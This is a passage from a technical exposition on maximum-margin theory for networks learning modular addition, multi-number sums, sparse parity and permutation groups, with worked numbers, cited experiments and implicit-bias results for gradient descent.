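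An optimal neuron of amplitude λ contributes (λ³/2)cos_k(a + b − c) and eight unwanted waves, such as one in a + b + c and one in c alone. The unwanted waves are independent of the wanted one and can't replace any of it. The values of λ³ at frequency k must therefore add up to 4γ*/p, which is the same number for every k. Since λ is proportional to the neuron's norm r, the sums of r³ are equal too. Over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies they add up to 1, so

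$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{frequency }k} r_i^3=\frac{2}{p-1}.$$

That is 1/3 for each frequency at p = 7 and 1/56 at p = 113. The number of neurons can differ between frequencies. One frequency could have eight neurons and another eighty, provided that the eighty have smaller norms. Doubling the number of equal neurons at a frequency reduces each one's norm by about 21%.

The unwanted waves must cancel among neurons of the same frequency, because neurons with other frequencies produce different waves in c. The wave in c alone has phase φ_w, and the wave in a + b + c has phase 2φ_w. Two neurons can cancel the first wave only if they are equally large and their output phases differ by half a turn. Their phases in the second wave then differ by a full turn, so those waves add up. Each frequency therefore needs at least three neurons, and six are enough, by the construction with phases in steps of 60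 degrees. At p = 71, the smallest maximum-margin network has between 105 and 210 neurons.

Trained networks come close to this cancellation. He and colleagues took the neurons of one frequency from their ReLU network and multiplied the input phases by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each time, the multiplied phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, with average sines and cosines near 0. The amplitudes were also nearly identical across neurons. In a quadratic network with shared input weights, the unwanted waves that can cancel have two or four times the input phase, so such a spread would remove them. He and colleagues call the resulting output a flawed indicator function. It is a spike with extra peaks at 2a and 2b, which shared weights make unavoidable.

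Morwani and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency in their networks trained at p = 71. This is only weak evidence for the margin account, because the maximum margin fixes the sums of cubed norms, not the counts. Assigning frequencies to 500 neurons at random would also produce fairly even counts.

### The price of a missing frequency

To see how much margin depends on having every frequency, let c_k be the share of the summed cubes that belongs to frequency k, and suppose that the unwanted waves cancel, as they do in the eight-neuron construction. A share of 2/(p − 1) gives a wave of amplitude 2γ*/p, so a share of c_k gives one of amplitude c_kγ*(p − 1)/p. At a wrong answer that is off by d, the cosine of frequency k falls from 1 to cos(2πkd/p), so the margin as a fraction of the maximum is

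$$\frac{h}{\gamma^*}=\frac{p-1}{p}\;\min_{d\neq0}\;\sum_k c_k\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{p}\Big).$$

If K frequencies have equal shares of 1/K, this becomes

$$\frac{h}{\gamma^*}=\Big(1-\frac MK\Big)\frac{p-1}{p},$$

where M is the largest sum of the K cosines at a wrong answer.

No other arrangement of neurons with the same shares gives a larger margin. The smallest lead can't exceed the correct answer's lead over the answers off by d and by −d, averaged over all input pairs. Other arrangements can't raise this average, because the unwanted waves average to zero whether or not they cancel, and misaligned phases or mixed neurons only weaken the wanted waves.

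For p = 7 the cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 in some order at every wrong answer.

- With one frequency, M = 0.62 and the network has (1 − 0.62) × 6/7, or 32%, of the maximum margin.
- With two frequencies at equal shares, M is −0.5 minus the missing cosine, because all three add up to −0.5. The missing cosine can be as low as −0.90, so M = 0.40 and the fraction is (1 − 0.40/2) × 6/7, or 69%.
- Two frequencies do better with unequal shares. For frequencies 1 and 2, the best shares are 36% and 64%. The weighted cosines then add up to 0.079 at d = 1 and at d = 3, which gives (1 − 0.079) × 6/7, or 79%.
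- With three frequencies at equal shares, M = −0.5 and the fraction is (1 + 0.5/3) × 6/7 = 1.

Merely having all three is not enough. If their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, the network has only 83% of the maximum.

For comparison, dividing the memorizing network's margin by γ* gives

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt3\,p^2}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{27}{2}}\;\sqrt p\,(p-1)=\frac{\sqrt2\,(p-1)}{p^{3/2}},$$

which is 46% at p = 7. This is more than a network with one frequency has and less than a network with two. Pure sinusoids therefore don't guarantee a larger margin than memorizing. They need company from other frequencies.

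### From one frequency to 56

The gap is wider at p = 113, the modulus Nanda and colleagues used. The next table applies the formula for equal shares to several sets of frequencies, including the sets of three, four and five that their trained transformers kept.

| Frequencies at p = 113 | M | Fraction of the maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 0.998 | 0.15% |
| 1, 15 | 1.83 | 8.5% |
| none (memorizing network) | – | 13% |
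| 40, 44, 53 | 2.45 | 18% |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.63 | 34% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.59 | 48% |
| the 28 that are squares modulo 113, up to sign | 2.41 | 91% |
| any 55 | 0.50 | 98% |
| all 56 | −0.50 | 100% |

For the set of five, the hardest wrong answer is off by 16. The five cosines there are 0.99, 0.96, 0.34, 0.94 and −0.65. Their unrounded values add up to 2.59, so the fraction is (1 − 2.59/5) × 112/113, or 48%. The transformer used its five frequencies unequally, with strengths that Nanda and colleagues measured at about 42 to 67 in their units. With these strengths as the shares c_k, the hardest wrong answer is instead off by 22, and the fraction rises only slightly, to 50%.

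These percentages describe the margins of quadratic networks built with the transformers' frequencies, not those of the transformers themselves. A transformer has attention layers and ReLU neurons, and weight decay penalizes its L2 norm. Under that norm, even the comparison with memorizing gives a different result.

The row with 28 frequencies relies on a classical result of Gauss. When p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the cosines whose frequencies are squares modulo p, up to sign, add up to either (√p − 1)/4 or (−√p − 1)/4 at every wrong answer. At p = 113 the larger value is 2.41, so these frequencies reach (1 − 2.41/28) × 112/113, or 91%, of the largest margin. If half of the frequencies are well chosen, the other half therefore add only the remaining 9%.

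Dropping one frequency from the full set lowers the margin by less than 2% at equal shares, but the loss can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose frequency m is missing. Take a weighted average of the leads over the wrong answers, where the answer off by d has weight (1 − cos(2πmd/p))/p. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. With these weights, cos(2πkd/p) averages 0 for every frequency k other than m, so the sum in the margin formula averages 1 and its minimum is at most 1. A network without frequency m can therefore have at most (p − 1)/p of the maximum margin.

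At p = 113 this limit is 99.1%. A quadratic network whose margin is above this limit must use all 56 frequencies, but one at 90% of the maximum margin could be using half of them. Readers can therefore infer little about the number of frequencies from a plot in which the margin approaches its theoretical maximum, unless the last percent is visible.

### How many frequencies larger tables need

As the modulus p grows, a fixed number of frequencies can achieve only a smaller fraction of the maximum margin. With K frequencies, each of the p possible offsets d from the correct answer puts the K waves at certain points in their cycles. If we cut each cycle into slightly fewer than p^{1/K} equal arcs, there are fewer combinations of arcs than offsets, so two offsets must share a combination. The difference between these two offsets is the offset of a wrong answer at which every wave is within about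 p^{−1/K} of a turn from its peak. Since 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, the correct answer's lead over that wrong answer is at most about 2π²p^{−2/K} of the maximum margin, however the weight is shared among the frequencies.

The quantity 1 − M/K is the *spectral gap* of a random walk on a clock with p hours. At each step, the walker picks one of the K frequencies at random and moves that many hours forward or backward. The eigenvalues of this walk are the averages of the K cosines at the different offsets. The largest is 1 and the second largest is M/K. The gap between them measures how quickly the walker's position becomes random, so a set of frequencies preserves a large margin when steps of those sizes randomize the position quickly.

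Hermon and Olesker-Taylor (2021) proved in *Geometry of Random Cayley Graphs of Abelian Groups* that for any K steps the gap is at most a constant times p^{−2/K}. They also showed that random steps come within a constant factor of this limit with probability approaching 1 as K grows.

The memorizing network's fraction of the maximum margin falls like p^{−1/2} as p grows. With one frequency the fraction falls like p^{−2}, with two at least as fast as p^{−1}, and with three at least as fast as p^{−2/3}, so memorizing has the larger margin in all three cases for large enough p. With five or more well-chosen frequencies, the fraction falls more slowly than it does for memorizing. The number of frequencies K has to grow in proportion to log p to keep the fraction from falling at all.

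McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reached the same logarithm from the other direction. They asked how many random frequencies K make the correct answer's lead larger than δK with probability at least ρ, when every cosine has amplitude 1. Their estimate is

$$K>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

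With ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, the right side is ln p, or 4.7 at p = 113. McCracken and colleagues describe the lead as growing with log p because they don't rescale the weights, so each added frequency brings new weights of the same size. After dividing by K, as the L2,3 norm requires, the lead is a roughly constant 15% of the maximum margin. The estimate is rough because the derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak.

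Getting from a fixed fraction of the margin to nearly all of it takes many more frequencies. *Eigenvalues of Cayley graphs* (2018) reviews a theorem of Alon and Roichman that implies that on the order of log(p)/ε² random elements are very likely enough to bring M/K down to ε. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes four times as many frequencies. A training method that only approximately maximizes the margin would therefore strongly favor going from one frequency to five, but only very weakly favor adding the fifty-sixth.

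## The margin argument for sums of several numbers, parity and other groups

Researchers have also applied the certificate method to sums of more than two numbers, the parity of a few hidden bits, and the composition of permutations. In all three tasks, each neuron of a maximum-margin network specializes, as in modular addition, because it multiplies several amplitudes and a fixed norm therefore contributes more to the margin when it is concentrated. In modular addition, the network as a whole also uses every available feature. This remains true for longer sums, but only for some groups.

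### Sums of more than two numbers

Let k now be the number of numbers to add, and write ζ for a frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* analyzes the network

$$f(a_1,\dots,a_k)[c]=\sum_{i=1}^m\big(u_{i,1}(a_1)+\dots+u_{i,k}(a_k)\big)^k\,w_i(c),$$

in which each neuron has k lists of input weights and takes a kth power instead of a square. The degree is k + 1, so the matching norm is the L2,k+1 norm, the (k+1)-th root of the sum of $r_i^{k+1}$. If the network has at least $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, its largest normalized margin on the table of all $p^k$ sums is

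$$\gamma^*=\frac{1}{p-1}\cdot\frac{2\,k!}{\sqrt{p^{\,k-1}\,(2k+2)^{k+1}}}.$$

In any network that reaches this margin, each neuron consists of k + 1 cosines that share a frequency and an amplitude, and its k input phases add up to its output phase. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Setting k = 2 gives the width and margin for two numbers.

The kth power suits the task because expanding it produces a product of all k inputs. The expansion also contains many products that omit at least one input, but these average to zero over the table, as the squared terms do for two numbers. The remaining term is k! times $u_1(a_1)\cdots u_k(a_k)\,w(a_1+\dots+a_k)$, which has k + 1 factors, so a frequency with share s of the neuron's squared norm contributes in proportion to $s^{(k+1)/2}$. The advantage of using a single frequency therefore grows with k. Splitting the squared norm evenly between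 two frequencies leaves 71% of the best average margin when k = 2, 50% when k = 3, 35% when k = 4 and 25% when k = 5.

They also need much wider networks. The wave that peaks at the correct sum expands into $2^k$ products of sines and cosines, and the construction uses $2^{k-1}$ neurons to isolate each one. For k = 3, four neurons do this:

$$(x+y+z)^3-(x+y-z)^3-(x-y+z)^3+(x-y-z)^3=24xyz.$$

That makes 8 neurons per frequency for a sum of two numbers, 32 for three, 128 for four and 512 for five. The paper notes that a smaller width may be enough.

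Its experiments use exactly the width in the theorem:

| Numbers added | p | Neurons | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 1,536 | 912,673 |
| 4 | 47 | 2,944 | 4,879,681 |
| 5 | 23 | 5,632 | 6,436,343 |

In each case the trained weights were cosines, nearly all the strength of each neuron's input weights lay at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. The networks were trained on a random half of the possible inputs, whereas the theorem assumes all of them. According to the main text, training used stochastic gradient descent, but the appendix lists settings for AdamW, whose built-in weight decay penalizes the L2 norm, so it is unclear whether these runs penalized the norm in the theorem. The runs do show that single-frequency neurons still appear with longer sums and partial data.

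The same paper trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on sums of three numbers modulo 61, four numbers modulo 31 and five numbers modulo 17. The product of a head's key and query matrices, which determines how strongly positions attend to each other, formed a two-dimensional cosine pattern. These patterns resemble the theory, but they do not test it because no margin theorem covers these transformers.

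The paper also reports that grokking weakens as k grows, and presents this as support for its analysis, since longer sums need more neurons to reach the maximum margin. The evidence is thin because p and the dataset size changed along with k. To keep the datasets at similar sizes, the researchers lowered p from 97 to 31, 11 and 5 as k rose from 2 to 5, but the sizes still ranged from 3,125 to 29,791.

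### Parity

Adding bits modulo 2 gives their parity, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity becomes the product of the bits. In the *(n, k)-sparse parity* problem, the input has n such bits, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter.

Morwani and colleagues study networks with activation $x^k$ for this problem. A neuron has one input weight per bit and two output weights, one for the answer +1 and one for −1. With at least $2^{k-1}$ neurons, the largest L2,k+1 margin is

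$$\gamma^*=k!\,\sqrt{2\,(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}.$$

Each active neuron in a maximum-margin network has zero weight on the irrelevant bits. Its weights on the k relevant bits all have the same magnitude, which equals the norm of its pair of output weights. The output weights are equal and opposite, and the product of the signs of the k input weights determines which one is positive. This sign rule plays the same role as phase alignment in modular addition.

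The derivation is shorter than for modular addition. With only two answers there is a single wrong one, so nobody has to replace the highest wrong score by an average. When we average over all inputs, the only surviving term in the kth power is the one that contains each relevant bit exactly once. If β is the norm of the output pair, a neuron with the right signs has the average margin

$$\sqrt2\;k!\;|u_1u_2\cdots u_k|\,\beta .$$

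This is again a product of k + 1 numbers, and for a fixed sum of squares it is largest when they are all equal. Weight on an irrelevant bit uses up norm without increasing the product. For k = 4, a neuron with 10% of its squared norm on irrelevant bits reaches at most $0.9^{5/2}$, or about 77%, of the best average margin.

One such neuron cannot compute the parity of four bits, because a fourth power is never negative. Eight neurons can, and their unwanted terms cancel. Each has a different pattern of signs on its four weights, where flipping all four signs counts as the same pattern.

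Morwani and colleagues tested the case of 10 bits, 4 of them relevant. They trained 40 neurons with activation $x^4$ for 30,000 steps under a small L2,5 penalty. The normalized margin approached the theoretical maximum of 24√(2/3125), or about 0.607, and the neurons with the largest norms had the predicted weights. The weights on the four relevant bits came out equal in size, which is more telling than the reliance on those bits, because any network that solves the task has to rely on them.

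### Representations of a group

A *group* is a set with an associative operation, a neutral element, and an inverse for every element. The numbers modulo $p$ form a group under addition. The six permutations of three objects also form a group, called $S_3$, whose operation is carrying out one permutation after another. Order matters in $S_3$, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the other order.

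To do arithmetic with permutations, we can turn them into matrices. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. Combining two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. An assignment of matrices with this property is a *representation*, and the size of the matrices is its dimension. $S_3$ also has two representations of dimension 1. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns −1 to the three swaps and +1 to the rest.

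A representation is *irreducible* if no change of coordinates breaks all its matrices into smaller blocks at once. $S_3$ has only these three irreducible representations. Taking one matrix entry for all six permutations gives a list of six numbers, and there are 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 such lists across the three representations. Any list of weights on the six permutations is a unique combination of these six lists, just as any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations by multiples of 2πζ/p, and their entries are the sines and cosines of frequency ζ.

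The *character* χ of a representation is the sum of the diagonal entries of each matrix:

| | Identity | Each of 3 swaps | Each of 2 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The columns are the *conjugacy classes*. For permutations, each class contains all those with the same pattern of cycles. The character is largest at the identity, so a network can score a candidate c for the product ab by the character of abc⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. In modular addition this character is 2cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p), which peaks at the correct sum.

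### The theorem for groups

Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to quadratic networks trained on the full multiplication table of a finite group G. The group must have irreducible representations that can all be written with real matrices, with squared dimensions adding up to |G|, the number of elements. Addition modulo p fails this requirement for p > 2, which is why it needed a proof of its own. Let d stand for the dimension of a representation, and let all sums run over the nontrivial ones. The theorem has two further conditions:

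- The network has at least 2Σd³ neurons.
- For every conjugacy class C other than the identity, $\sum d^{3/2}\chi(C)<0$.

The largest L2,3 margin is then

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum d^{5/2}} .$$

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron's weights come from a single nontrivial representation, and every nontrivial representation appears in at least one neuron.

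The condition on characters comes from the average over wrong answers. In modular addition, equal weights on the wrong answers make all frequencies equally good for a neuron. With equal weights on the wrong permutations, a neuron's best average margin is proportional to 1/√d, so the sign would beat everything else. But the sign only distinguishes even permutations from odd ones and cannot identify the product. The proof needs weights that put all representations level, and these turn out to be

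$$\tau_C=-\frac{\sum d^{3/2}\chi(C)}{\sum d^{5/2}}$$

for each wrong answer in class C. An average cannot have negative weights, hence the condition. In $S_3$ the sum for a swap is −1 + 2.83 × 0 = −1, and for a rotation it is 1 − 2.83 = −1.83, so the condition holds. The weights are 0.150 for each swap and 0.275 for each rotation, which add up to 1 over the five wrong answers.

Morwani and colleagues report that the condition holds for permutations of up to five objects. It holds only narrowly for five, where the sum at a permutation that cycles all five objects is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70 = −0.30. It fails for six. At a permutation that cycles five of the six objects, the sign representation contributes 1, two representations of dimension 9 contribute −27 each, one of dimension 16 contributes 64, and the rest contribute nothing, for a total of +11.

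Where the condition fails, the method can still work with a subset of the representations and an equally large subset of the classes. Morwani and colleagues give two systems of linear equations for such a subset. If the solutions are nonnegative and nothing outside the subset does better, then the maximum-margin networks contain only the chosen representations, still with one per neuron. They do not prove that every group has a suitable subset. A missing representation shows that a network falls short of the maximum margin for $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, but does not by itself show this for groups in general.

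### Training on permutations of five objects

$S_5$ has 120 elements and six nontrivial irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The theorem requires 1,190 neurons. Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 2,000 neurons for 75,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with a small L2,3 penalty. They doubled the learning rate eight times, from 0.05 to 12.8. The normalized margin approached the theoretical maximum, about 0.00013. Each neuron began with a mixture of representations and ended with one. Smaller runs on $S_3$ and $S_4$ gave similar results.

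Representations of higher dimension ended up with more neurons, which agrees with the construction in the proof. The maximum margin also determines how much norm each representation gets. A representation of dimension d must contribute an amount proportional to d² to the correct answer's score, and an optimal neuron of norm r contributes an amount proportional to r³/√d. The cubed norms of the representation's neurons must therefore add up to a share proportional to $d^{5/2}$. The table compares this with the representation's share of squared norm in random initial weights, which averages d²/120.

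| Representation of $S_5$ | Share of cubed norms at the maximum margin | Average share of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Each of dimension 4 | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| Each of dimension 5 | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| Dimension 6 | 33.3% | 30.0% |

The values in the columns are close. But a process in which each neuron keeps the representation that was strongest in it at initialization would also favor the larger representations. The distribution of neurons is therefore weak evidence for the margin argument, and the measured margin is better evidence.

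### Representations or cosets

Before the margin theorem, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They proposed that the input weights turn a and b into matrices of a representation, the ReLU neurons multiply these matrices, and the output weights compute the character of abc⁻¹ from the product.

Their main network for $S_5$ had 128 neurons and used two representations, the sign and the *standard* representation, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Of the neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 to the sign, and 2 never switched on. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the standard representation of the product from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. This is good evidence that the neurons represent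 the product as a matrix, but it does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and gave an explanation of it that involves no matrix multiplication. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the group, such as the permutations that leave object 1 in place. Its *cosets* are its shifted copies, such as the permutations that send object 1 to object 3. In their account, a neuron's weights are constant on cosets, and each neuron rules out a set of candidate answers until only the product remains.

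Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found that the two descriptions are compatible. In all 100 of their networks trained on $S_5$, each neuron used one representation and had weights constant on cosets. They proved that a list of weights has both properties exactly when it has the form $x^{\top}\rho(g)\,y$, where ρ(g) is the matrix for g, one of the vectors x and y belongs to a finite set that the matrices permute, and some non-identity matrix leaves that vector fixed. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, one for each object that $S_5$ permutes.

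The standard representation shows how such neurons compute a product. Each of the five objects has a different number, and each pair (i, j) of objects has one neuron, 25 in all. The product ab means applying b first and then a.

1. The first input contributes the number of the object that a sends to i. The second contributes minus the number of the object to which b sends j.
2. If ab sends j to i, these are the same object, so the contributions cancel and the neuron is off.
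3. If the sum is positive, the neuron switches on and lowers the score of every candidate that sends j to i, relative to the others.

The correct product never loses score this way. For a wrong candidate, five neurons have pairs that match where it sends each object. Their sums add up to 0, because each object's number is added once and subtracted once. The sums are not all 0, so at least one is positive and the candidate loses score. The 25 neurons therefore compose any two permutations of five objects correctly. The permutations that send j to i form a coset, and the weights are combinations of entries of the standard matrices, so both accounts describe this circuit.

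To test how complete each explanation is, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained network faster than trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about 30% of the time needed to try every input. The program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation into a program may have been too pessimistic, so this result is weaker evidence against cosets than it appears. Their own explanation is also incomplete, since 38 of the networks did not fit it on inspection.

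The margin theorem supports part of this picture. When we follow the conditions for equality through its proof, an optimal neuron turns out to have the weights

$$u(g)=x^{\top}\rho(g)\,y,\qquad v(g)=y^{\top}\rho(g)\,z,\qquad w(g)=x^{\top}\rho(g)\,z,$$

up to scale, with three vectors x, y and z. This is phase alignment for groups. If ρ(g) is a rotation of the plane, the phases are differences between the directions of the three vectors, and the first two differences add up to the third. Wu and colleagues found neurons of this shape in their ReLU networks, apart from two minus signs that cancel.

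The theorem does not determine whether weights are constant on cosets, because any directions for x, y and z are equally good for a single neuron. Two constructions for the standard representation of $S_5$ show this, each using two neurons per choice of x, y and z to cancel the squares. If x and z run through the five object vectors and y runs through four perpendicular directions, the result is 200 optimal neurons with weights constant on cosets. If all three vectors run through four perpendicular directions in general position, the result is 128 optimal neurons with no such pattern. Either set can be used in a maximum-margin network. Addition modulo a prime has only trivial coset patterns, because its only subgroups are 0 by itself and the whole group.

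These networks also differ from the theorem's prediction in how many representations they use. Over 50 random starts on $S_5$, Chughtai and colleagues most often found two, and never the six-dimensional one, which would hold a third of the cubed norms at the maximum L2,3 margin. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their networks had ReLU neurons, ordinary weight decay, a table with some products held out, and far fewer than 1,190 neurons, but it limits what the theorem can explain about them. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign, although the product performs better for the same weight norm. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the standard representation needs fewer neurons. Its smallest permuted set has 5 vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the product's smallest set has 10 vectors and its circuit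 needs 100.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as an open problem, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies it through training dynamics.

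## From maximum margin to trained networks

Results about implicit bias partly connect the margin theorems to training. If the loss includes a penalty on the L2,3 norm, the weights with the lowest loss are maximum-margin solutions. Without a penalty, gradient descent still tends toward larger margins, but it favors the L2 margin and can end at weights that lack most frequencies.

### Why the worst cases take over

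Most of these results concern losses like cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. This loss never reaches 0. Once the network answers every example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed the simplest case, a linear classifier, which answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. They assume that some linear classifier gets every data point right, that the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and that gradient descent takes small enough steps. Under these assumptions, gradient descent turns the weights toward the direction with the largest L2 margin, from any starting point and with no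 penalty on the weights.

The exponential tail of the loss drives the weights toward the maximum margin. Suppose a data point with margin q has loss $e^{-q}$. A point with margin 10 then affects the gradient about 22,000 times as strongly as a point with margin 20. As the weights grow, these differences widen until nearly the whole gradient comes from the points with the smallest margin. In the limit, the weights are a combination of those points with nonnegative coefficients. This is the KKT condition for maximizing the margin, and for a linear classifier any KKT point is the global optimum.

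The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum is still of order 1/log t, so halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps.

The norm depends on the training method. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest margin under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, also has a different bias from gradient descent.

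### Training with a penalty

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a result that covers the quadratic network. It applies to any homogeneous network that can fit the data with a positive margin, when the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty μ‖θ‖^r, for any norm and any exponent r > 0. As the penalty strength μ goes to 0, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize the total loss approaches the maximum for that norm.

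To see why, let R be the norm of the weights, γ their normalized margin and ν the degree of the network. The total loss is then roughly

$$e^{-\gamma R^{\nu}}+\mu R^{r}.$$

Weights with a larger γ give the same first term at a smaller R, so their penalty is smaller. Morwani and colleagues rely on this theorem to connect their results to training, with the L2,3 norm as the penalty.

For modular addition the penalty doesn't even have to be small. Let φ(z) = log(1 + (p − 1)e^{−z}), which is the cross-entropy when the correct answer leads every wrong answer by z. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the leads, so for a given average lead it is smallest when all the leads are equal. The average lead over the full table is the average class-weighted margin, and for a network of L2,3 norm R this is at most γ\*R³. Therefore

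$$\text{average cross-entropy}+\mu R^r\;\ge\;\varphi(\gamma^*R^3)+\mu R^r .$$

For a given R, the two sides are equal only if all the leads equal γ\*R³, which makes the network a maximum-margin solution. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, such networks exist at every R. So for any strength of L2,3 penalty, the best weights have the maximum margin, unless the penalty is so strong that they are all zero. In a maximum-margin network, each neuron has one frequency, and the neurons together use every frequency.

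So under an L2,3 penalty, the only open question is whether gradient descent finds the best weights. Wei and colleagues' theorem does not settle this, because it is about minimizers and covers no training method. They also prove that a noisy version of gradient descent gets close to the lowest loss in polynomial time, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks where both the network and the penalty have degree 2. This excludes the quadratic network, which has degree 3.

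### Training without a penalty

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training itself, without a regularization penalty. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Their results cover gradient flow and, for smooth networks, gradient descent with small steps. They give the squaring activation as an example that is smooth enough, and they extend the results from two classes to many, using cross-entropy loss.

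The loss requirement is strict. With cross-entropy, the total loss over the data must fall below log 2, or about 0.69. At p = 71 the full table has 5,041 pairs, so the average loss must be below about 0.00014. A network that gives all 71 answers equal probability starts with an average loss of log 71, or about 4.3.

The margin itself can rise and fall in the short run, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed version. For the exponential loss it is

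$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|_2^{\nu}},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the total loss. With N data points, it differs from the normalized L2 margin by at most log N divided by ‖θ‖₂^ν, and this difference vanishes as the weights grow.

The proof splits each small step of training into a part along the current weights, which only makes them longer, and a part at right angles, which turns them. Write ρ for the norm of the weights and $\hat\theta$ for their direction. Lyu and Li show that

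$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\rho}\;\ge\;\nu\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log\rho}\Big\|^2 .$$

The right side is never negative, so the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weights turn. But the margin of weights of norm 1 has an upper limit, so the weights can't keep turning at a steady rate. At some moments they must hardly turn at all, and the gradient then points almost along the weights. This nearly satisfies the KKT condition, which requires the weights to be a nonnegative combination of the gradients of the smallest leads. Lyu and Li conclude that any direction the weights keep returning to is a KKT point of the L2 margin problem.

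The result leaves open whether the weights settle on a single direction. Lyu and Li built a smooth homogeneous function, based on one shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, show that for a class of functions that includes ordinary network layers, the direction of the weights traces a path of finite length and therefore converges. If the network is also smooth, the direction of the loss gradient lines up with the direction of the weights. They prove both results for binary classification and expect their tools to extend to cross-entropy with more than two classes.

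As in the linear case, progress is slow. Lyu and Li show that the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/\nu}$, which for the quadratic network is the cube root of log t. At this rate, a network that takes 1,000 steps to reach some norm would need about 10²⁴ steps to double it. In practice, raising the learning rate as the loss falls speeds up progress. When Lyu and Li did this with an image classifier, the normalized margin after 10,000 passes through the data was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

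These theorems leave two gaps between them and the one about modular addition. They concern the L2 margin instead of the L2,3 margin, and a KKT point need not be a global optimum.

### Which margin training favors

Gradient descent favors the L2 norm because it measures the length of a step by the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Wei and colleagues' theorem also leads to the L2 margin with ordinary weight decay.

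| Network | Penalty | Margin that gradient descent favors | Do we know the best weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | L2,3 | L2,3 | Yes |
| Quadratic | L2 or none | L2 | No |
| ReLU | L2 or none | L2 | No |

The theorem on modular addition therefore applies only to the setup in the first row, which few people use to train networks. The choice of norm also affects how many frequencies the best network keeps. For ReLU networks, no one has proved that the neurons with the largest L2 margin have a single frequency.

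Most experiments on modular addition don't use plain gradient descent either. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, which none of these theorems covers. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, used AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that controls the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch its input. With Muon, they trained wide two-layer networks to add several numbers and varied the strength of weight decay. Increasing weight decay up to a moderate strength led to larger normalized margins and better accuracy on unseen sums. When weight decay was stronger than that, the networks no longer fitted their training data.

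This suggests that the pull toward large margins extends beyond plain gradient descent. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the weights, because Huang and Li used yet another way of normalizing the margin. For ReLU networks, they divided by the Frobenius norm of the input weights, which is their L2 norm, and by the maximum stretch of the output weights. They also ignored the worst 0.5% of data points, since a few outliers often determined the minimum. Huang and Li cite other 2025 work that extends the theory, by Cai and colleagues to gradient descent in non-homogeneous deep networks and by Fan and colleagues to Muon with separable data in many classes.

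### A network that never gains its missing frequencies

Lyu and Li note that a KKT point need not have the largest margin, and Morwani and colleagues give the same caveat, citing Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022). In modular addition, we can explicitly construct KKT points that don't have the largest margin.

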